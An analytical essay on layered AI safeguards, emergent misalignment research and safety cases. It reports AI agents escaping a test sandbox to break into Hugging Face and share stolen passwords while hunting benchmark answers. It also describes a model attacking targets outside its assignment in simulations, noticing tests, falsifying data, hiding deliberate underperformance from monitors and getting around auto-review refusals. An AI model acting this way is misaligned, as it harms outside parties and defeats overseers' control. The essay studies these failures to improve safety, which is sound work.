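The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, often tests models with some safeguards off to see what the models would attempt without them. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every outside system, so Astra could not harm real ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment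 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. In some runs, Astra invented false identities and tried to plant malicious code in open-source software.

OpenAI's system card reports early results from this work, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A clearer sentence in the instructions cut the misbehavior rate by about 97%, even though AISI had switched off the classifiers. AISI's later report gave an overall rate of 29.2%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Rates this far apart are hard to use without knowing which simulations each covers.

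AISI's finding also seems to conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and planted a "honeypot", a tempting target the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. So Astra looked safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in AISI's, with the cyber safeguards off in both. OpenAI cautions that its test covered only two planted services. A model that leaves those alone may still attack an open-source project.

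Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected that it was in a simulation. Its reasoning often mentioned this possibility and sometimes correctly identified unrealistic details. If Astra attacks only targets it has identified as fake, AISI's results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The same problem can make a model look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, found that it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

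In December, AISI reported that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't describe the public product. The results show the kind of attack the safeguards have to prevent, but don't measure how often the safeguards would prevent it.

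### The case for layering

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI argues that an attacker facing several independent controls has to defeat all of them, and that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust. For biological risks, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping to make their failures less correlated, but it doesn't report how correlated they still are. Separate training is a sensible precaution, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes.

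Evaluators have found that better safeguards make attacks harder but not impossible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the model with stronger safeguards. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. If developers claim only that layers make attacks harder, the difference in effort supports them, and the remaining vulnerabilities are consistent with their claim.

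Monitoring works for some failures and not others. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that read its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. But the first layer of the production monitor flagged only 2.1% of cases in which OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks on purpose and to hide this. Breaking into a server leaves obvious traces, whereas deliberately poor code looks much like an honest mistake.

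### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were working on. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

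The escape gives some evidence about the collapse claim. One agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the inner layer's failure had not disabled the outer one. The agent got out only after exploiting a weakness in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the test environment. The record contains no sign that the first layer's failure caused the second's.

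Detection also failed to prevent the escape. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory. It took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing two days later. Within days, agents found another way out. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not notice until July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account as one of failing to notice or act on several warnings.

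In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it believed, "based on retrospective testing", that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident. Its technical report makes the weaker claim that the safeguards would have *detected* the incident as unsafe, and describes three tests.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | They would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym replies. | Whether they would have stopped every agent before it escaped |
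| The instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Attacks on forbidden infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of their former rate. | Whether the remaining attacks would have succeeded |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. | What the agents would have done after a refusal |

OpenAI calls the second and third results preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is large, but there were many chances to escape. ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no model had solved. If agents would attack forbidden infrastructure in 55% of these, roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the honeypot test, and the safeguard cut this to 0.55%, one would still expect about one attack in a single pass through the 198 tasks. One success could also help many other agents, because they shared stolen passwords and methods on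 a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory.

The auto-review test has a different weakness. OpenAI replayed actions recorded from agents that never received a refusal, so the test couldn't measure whether a blocked agent would try something else. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an auto-review refusal in 5% of runs. In most of those runs it repeated a similar command, and in 0.3% of all runs it exploited gaps in the reviewer's set-up.

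The classifiers are the strongest part of OpenAI's case, since they might have blocked the hacking tasks before the agents had any reason to escape. The statement would then be true of ExploitGym, but we would still know little about agents that get stuck on a task the classifiers allow. In May, for example, an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to break into Artifactory because it couldn't open some linked files. The statement also assumes that the safeguards would have worked on the research model responsible for most of the incident. OpenAI trains one kind of classifier separately for each model, and it never intended to release the research model.

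A direct test would repeat the incident in a sealed copy of the environment, with simulated outside companies. OpenAI would use the same models, tasks, time limits and flaws in Artifactory, but with the July production safeguards on and able to block actions. If any agent broke into the simulated Hugging Face, that would contradict the claim of prevention, even if a monitor raised an alarm. If no agent did in many repetitions, the claim would have much better support than it gets from replaying old actions. OpenAI could still object to an unfavourable result on the grounds that the copy was inaccurate, so it would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an accurate copy.

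## Does altering a model's training bring down the behaviour built on it?

Switching off a classifier leaves the model behind it unchanged. Researchers can do more damage by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to text. If we treat the weights as the lower layer, then refusals, honesty and obedience to the system prompt are behaviour that rests on them. The closest test of the collapse claim in language models is to fine-tune a model on bad examples and measure how much of that behaviour remains.

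| Outcome | What testers would see | Does the collapse claim predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The model no longer gives sensible replies of any kind. | Yes, if the claim covers everything the model does |
| Loss of safety with ability intact | The model still writes, reasons and codes, but it is dishonest or harmful on all sorts of subjects. | Yes, if the claim covers only safe behaviour |
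| Loss confined to some prompts | The model misbehaves on certain prompts and behaves normally on the rest. | No |

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. Afterwards the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

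Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code. Their explanation was that an assistant who writes flawed code for a teacher need not be malicious, whereas one who gives it to an unsuspecting user probably is.

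The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model the eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

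| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered every model's score by at least 25 points. Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so the flaws in the code don't explain their whole decline. Qwen3's score fell about a third as much with secure code as with insecure code.

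The models kept most of their abilities. No model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by a statistically detectable amount. Costa and Vicente also tested GPT-4o on looking up numbers in a table and replying in a fixed format, and it got all 300 items right after training on insecure code. Honesty declined more. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

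The models also became worse at playing characters. Costa and Vicente had them answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people, ten times each. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. A measure of how consistently each character answered across repeats fell by 75% on average after insecure code. Costa and Vicente call this "persona-model collapse", but the measure also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the inconsistency came from fine-tuning in general.

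### Differences between models

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first experiments suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, with two training runs for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs.

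Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models. But medical advice is much closer than code to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety, so some of that result may be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread to new subjects.

The amount of training also affected whether models became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the new coding skill without a detectable loss of alignment. As with the gradual lesions in animals, a single measurement at the end would not have shown when behaviour changed.

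Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison, with 13 sets of bad training data and eight open-weight models. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaved at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is

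Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

For example, if the rate of misbehaviour rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway from 20% to 100%.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
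| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ability here means the average score on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Six of the eight models stayed within two points of their earlier scores. However, most of them rambled or misunderstood the prompt more often, so the loss of safety came with some general damage. Domingues and colleagues calculated the misbehaviour rates from coherent replies only.

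The two newest models were the least affected, but Qwen3.8's result may be weak evidence about its safety training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the models by adding small adjustments to selected parts. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the adjustments reached the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, in only 16 of its 64 layers. The fine-tuning may therefore not have compromised the model enough. Fine-tuning all the weights would test this explanation.

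Averages also don't show which behaviour changed. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but it raised discrimination (Δ = 0.18). Someone who used only those questions would have concluded that the training had no effect.

### Personas and reversal

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training a model on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects also causes emergent misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers caused it too. The team then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features.

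The feature with the most influence on misalignment normally activated on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues could make the original model misbehave by strengthening this "toxic persona" feature and make the misaligned models behave better by weakening it. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, who also misbehave in other ways.

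Other evidence supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction in the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. Blocking a random direction reduced misalignment only to 4.4%.

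If the persona account is right, fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model could already imitate and need not destroy anything. The ease of reversal fits that account. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o again after its training on insecure code, this time on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, and the remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. Training on so few examples could hardly have rebuilt honesty and concern for users from nothing.

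### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

The repair was less complete than it appears from these scores. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the usual questions almost disappeared. But when a system message asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, misaligned answers were about ten times more common, at 0.41%. That rate is still low, so the later training had removed most of the problem.

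Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid much more of the misalignment. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. With the Python system message, the rate was 25.0%. In another experiment, the researchers mixed harmless recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. The model answered ordinary questions safely but sometimes gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned fishing or the sea.

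These results also complicate the original teaching control. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples behaved well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar remark about preparing a class. Models trained on secure code did not. For GPT-4o models trained on the teaching examples, the rate was only 0.3%. A legitimate reason for the flawed code therefore prevented misalignment in most conversations, but not in all of them for GPT-4.1.

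Early stopping can have the same weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts on models whose training they had stopped before misalignment appeared. Stopping early seems to have worked for DeepSeek-V3.1, which did about as badly as a copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B did about as badly as its fully trained, misaligned version.

There is less evidence about obedience to the system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on some answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system message telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system message, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. They claimed to be him much more often when a new system message told them *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The models were apparently reacting to the familiar words and not to the meaning of the instruction. The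 rates varied widely between training runs, and another message gave different results.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at following instructions without making it malicious. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 9,600 short factual questions and answers. Their MMLU scores stayed within three points of where they started, but their scores on tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average. One model, asked for a letter entirely in lower case, wrote a single sentence with capitals. Multiple-choice scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a model's abilities are intact. The experiment did not put system and user instructions in conflict, so it doesn't measure whether the order of priority between them survives fine-tuning.

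None of these experiments produced total loss. Models usually lost some of their safe behaviour but kept most of their abilities. Even on the questions that showed the problem most clearly, about 80% of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned, so its safe behaviour did not collapse by the robot example's threshold of fewer than one success in ten. When developers mixed in harmless examples or added them afterwards, the remaining loss of safety appeared mostly on certain prompts, which the collapse claim does not predict.

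### Shallow alignment

Refusals have a weakness of their own. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, which had received no such training. They went through harmful answers one token at a time and measured how much the two models' predictions of the next token differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

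D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the base model's. If the two models agree, the result is 0. If the safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 99% and "Sure" 1%, while the base model gives each 50%, the result is about 0.64.

The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening was nearly enough to make a reply safe. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, a safety-trained model often continued a harmful answer that had already begun.

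The rest of a refusal therefore depends on its opening, and often disappears without it. This is closer to collapse than anything in the studies of insecure code. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A base model already tends to continue a text in the way it began, so safety training changes the first tokens of a response and has little effect on later ones.

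Later models had the same weakness to different degrees. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found it in OpenAI's gpt-oss, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could recover further into a harmful reply, though not reliably. When the team reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through the reply, many models started refusing. These models had kept the ability to refuse, much as the rats had kept their fear of the tone while the frontal cortex suppressed it.

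In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but it cited Qi and colleagues' 2024 work, so this is not new evidence. Better training can make alignment deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reordered the training examples for three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the new order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found that their predictions differed from the base model's throughout the reply. Both results come from experimental training methods, so they don't establish how deep alignment goes in the newest commercial models.

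### Are weights and behaviour separate layers?

There is a good case that weights and behaviour are not two separate layers, although the discussion so far has treated them that way. The robot's wandering modules are separate parts, which stay in place when an engineer disconnects the avoidance layer. A refusal is what the weights produce when the model receives a certain prompt, so it could not stay in place without them.

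On this view, the claim that changing the weights changes the behaviour is true of every language model, but it does not predict which behaviour will change or by how much. It fits the large shift in Ministral and the tiny one in Qwen3.8 equally well. Parnas's warning about unspecified hierarchies applies here too.

The weights still matter for prediction despite the objection. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, misaligned by training on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. Nobody would expect this from reading the numbers, so explaining it requires looking at what training on them does to the weights, but it doesn't require dividing the model into layers.

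A layered description adds something only if it divides the model, or its training, into smaller parts. The stages of training can be treated as layers, with the initial training on text at the bottom and safety training on top. Fine-tuning that damages the top layer should then return the model to the behaviour of its base version, as in Jackson's theory of dissolution. Losing safety while keeping ability would be graceful degradation, because the lost layer was the highest one. If the layers were instead the weights and, above them, safe behaviour, the same observation would count as collapse.

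Giordani (2025) defends this account in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which compares three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, an instruction-trained version, and a misaligned version made by further training the instruction-trained one on insecure code. The base and misaligned versions assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-trained version assigned it a much lower probability. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models lost more alignment, which also fits the account, though they note that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning.

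Other results are harder to explain as a return to the base model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, two base models with no safety training became more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in one run out of two. Losing earlier training may contribute to emergent misalignment, but it can't be the whole cause.

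Some studies look for separate parts inside the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that trace safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads (small units of the attention mechanism) or to as few as 5% of a model's neurons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that such findings support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular. The findings don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

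The most useful distinction so far is between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Further fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new examples are harmless. If refusal depends on recognition, the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's ability to recognise harmful requests, or it may have left that ability intact and changed only how the model responds to them. The refusal rate alone can't show which happened.

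In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes kept between 97% and 113% of their original separation in every version, including those that answered most of the harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, they kept a median of 38% in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

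The fine-tuning had therefore weakened refusals without removing the information that a request was harmful. The statement that behaviour rests on weights could not have predicted this. The finding doesn't establish that refusal depends on recognising harm, because a probe detects information whether or not the model uses it. It also doesn't test the claim that refusal would collapse without that recognition, since all 138 versions still had the information.

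## Do safety cases for layered systems say what would refute them?

A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from the results of tests on a model's layers to the developer's decision about whether to train or release the model. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the makers of cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings now use them too. A good safety case for a layered system should let a reader work out which layers can fail before the developer has to withdraw the main claim.

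### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the model cannot write a working computer virus". Evidence is a test result or some other record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

Developers sometimes leave out the argument connecting their evidence to their safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A failed attack in a test supports that claim only if the testers were about as good as real attackers, and without an argument developers don't have to defend that assumption.

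The main claim is that the system is safe enough, so it also needs a number for how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no "unacceptable risk", but neither phrase gives that number.

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding assistant for six months and is worried that someone will use it to attack a power company. The top claim is that the chance of a successful attack is below 3%. It rests on three sub-claims:

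- **The model cannot do it.** It failed all 50 attack tasks in a test. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, put this kind of argument, total inability, first among their four categories.
- **Safeguards would stop it.** Red-teamers could not get useful help with an attack past the classifiers.
- **Monitoring would catch it.** In a drill, staff noticed a simulated attack and cut off the user in time.

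The developer estimates that the three sub-claims have a 10%, 10% and 20% chance of being false. If someone is certain to attempt the attack, and it succeeds only if all three are false, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, assuming independence.

| Sub-claims found to be false | Chance of a successful attack | Is it still below 3%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | Yes |
| The model cannot do it | 2% | Yes |
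| Safeguards would stop it | 2% | Yes |
| Monitoring would catch it | 1% | Yes |
| Monitoring and either of the others | 10% | No |
| The model cannot do it, and safeguards would stop it | 20% | No |

The top claim still holds if any one of the sub-claims fails, but not if two or more do. This depends on the threshold and on how the sub-claims combine. If the developer had promised a chance below 1.5%, the top claim would still hold only if the monitoring claim were the one that failed. If safety required all three sub-claims to be true, the same estimates would give only a 65% chance of safety, and the case would fail if any one sub-claim did.

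The calculation also assumes that the sub-claims fail independently. Suppose the red-teamers used the same 50 tasks to judge whether the help they got was useful. If the tasks are unrealistic, the model may be more capable than it seemed and the safeguards may have let through help that mattered. Say there is a 5% chance that the tasks are unrealistic and both sub-claims are false. Even if each sub-claim still has a 10% chance of being false overall, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.2% to about 1%.

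This also affects whether the developer could drop a branch of the argument. If the sub-claims are independent, the case doesn't need monitoring, because the other two sub-claims already bring the chance down to 1%. With the shared tasks, those two bring it down only to about 5%, so the top claim fails without monitoring.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason that would undermine a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A developer who lists defeaters in advance is listing the conditions under which the case would be wrong. The most useful ones come with an observation that would show whether they are true. The coding assistant's case might include these:

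| Defeater | What it undermines | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed the tasks on purpose. | The evidence that it cannot attack | It completes them after further training to do its best. |
| Red-teamers had two days, and attackers will have six months. | The inference from the red-team's failure to the strength of the safeguards | A longer exercise finds a way through. |
| Attackers can spread their work over many accounts. | The claim that monitoring would catch them | Staff miss a drill that uses 20 accounts. |
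| Two sub-claims depend on the same 50 tasks. | The assumption that they fail independently | On more realistic tasks, the model succeeds and the help that got through turns out to be useful. |

Writing the list beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If staff fail to detect the drill, the developer cannot easily claim that spreading an attack over 20 accounts was an unfair test.

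Some defeaters cannot be ruled out by observation. For example, a model may still have hidden abilities after any number of failed attempts to bring them out. A developer can reduce this doubt by trying harder, but can't remove it, so the safety case should state how much effort is enough.

A developer's list of defeaters can also be incomplete, because it can't include an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning confidence that no remaining doubt would overturn. By Herley's reasoning, one new defeater can show that a case didn't meet this standard, but no observation can show that a case has met it.

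### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A list of defeaters is of little use if the person approving the release doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but is becoming weaker evidence because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

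They propose that decision-makers make a second, smaller safety case about their own understanding. Its top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. As evidence, the decision-maker explains the system and the safety argument, reasons about them, makes predictions, challenges them, and revises their view when something changes. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether it matters. For the coding assistant, a fair test would be to ask the decision-maker what happens to the 0.2% if the 50 tasks turn out to be unrealistic.

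Barrett and colleagues also want the case to identify its "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the decision. One example is treating two sub-claims as independent. In the coding assistant's case, this simplification is close enough while the developer keeps monitoring, since both 0.2% and 1% are below 3%, but not if the developer drops it.

They tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. They started from a safety case by Google DeepMind and, as they went, withdrew one of its justifications and revised the defeaters. Three of the challenges they considered were about timing, and any of these could make monitoring useless even if it detects every problem. Too much time may pass between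 detecting a problem and responding to it, the AI may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and the company may already have shipped products containing the bad code.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the method was "generative", because using it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. The method can therefore expose weaknesses in a case, but we don't yet know whether it leads to better decisions, because they did the analysis themselves and have not yet tried their tests of understanding on a decision-maker. They add that a customer such as RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model it buys, which AI developers do not currently provide. Without one, the customer has to take the lowest-level claims in its own case on trust.

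### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, say they focus on deployment decisions and a limited "deployment window".

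Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing an engine by firing birds at it is one step in a long argument that the aircraft is safe. The equivalent for AI would include decisions made before and during training, such as changing training to limit what a model learns about weapons, or not building a model whose reasoning people can't read.

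These extra steps would make a safety case easier to refute. If the case rests only on testers having found nothing wrong, only a new test or an accident can contradict it. When a developer also claims that altered training has kept the model ignorant of weapons, other people can check that claim before release by testing the model's knowledge or trying to teach it what was left out.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers use the engineering literature. One proposal would turn the arguments in safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid them. Another would have reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others have considered and rejected risk cases. That is a reason for caution, but a risk case is a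 natural place to list defeaters that the developer would rather omit. AI developers may have stronger commercial reasons to omit them than a defence ministry does.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's worry that safety cases harm how developers think. He would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They see this as a version of an old complaint about "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case as a form to approve a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues propose basing the case on a risk assessment, in which engineers identify the dangerous events, estimate and control the risk of each, set an acceptable level of risk, and record all of this.

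Their case study applies the remedy to two events: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model only appearing to share its developers' aims. It draws on AI researchers' earlier safety-case sketches but starts from the dangerous event instead of a type of argument such as inability. A developer who starts from the event has to look for evidence of inability and also ask what else could lead to the event. If the developer sets the acceptable level of risk before testing, it can't quietly raise that level from 3% to 5% when the results are disappointing.

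The critique relies heavily on the record of other industries. Those industries have used safety cases for decades, which is some evidence that safety cases work, but they also have inspectors, accident investigations and strict rules, any of which may have done more to prevent accidents.

### Do safety cases improve decisions?

To find out, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about the same systems, some with hidden faults. One group would also get a safety case. If both groups approved the same number of faulty systems, the safety case would not have helped reviewers catch the faults. If the group with the safety case approved more of them, that would support Greenblatt's worry.

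The best-known reviews of the question rely on other kinds of evidence. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed the literature and interviewed practitioners about the claimed benefits of assurance cases, then set out the evidence for and against each one. Interviews can show why engineers value a method, but the people who use it are not neutral judges of whether it works.

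Other researchers have proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway reviewed these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment, and that the methods could also produce implausible answers.

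Suppose a safety case needs ten sub-claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the developer then splits each sub-claim in two to explain the case in more detail, and the reviewer again gives every part 95%, confidence falls to 36%, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. A careful reviewer would give the smaller parts higher numbers, but then the result depends on the reviewer's skill at choosing numbers, which the calculation was supposed to replace.

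Numbers in a safety case can still be useful. The estimates for the coding assistant showed which pairs of failures matter and how much depends on the shared tasks. Those conclusions would hold even if the estimates changed moderately, so they deserve much more trust than the 0.2% figure itself.

### Are three layers "structurally required"?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* claims that properly certifying an agent built on a language model requires at least three separate layers of checks. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. The robot's language model writes a plan, which three layers then check.

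- The user layer compares the plan with the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
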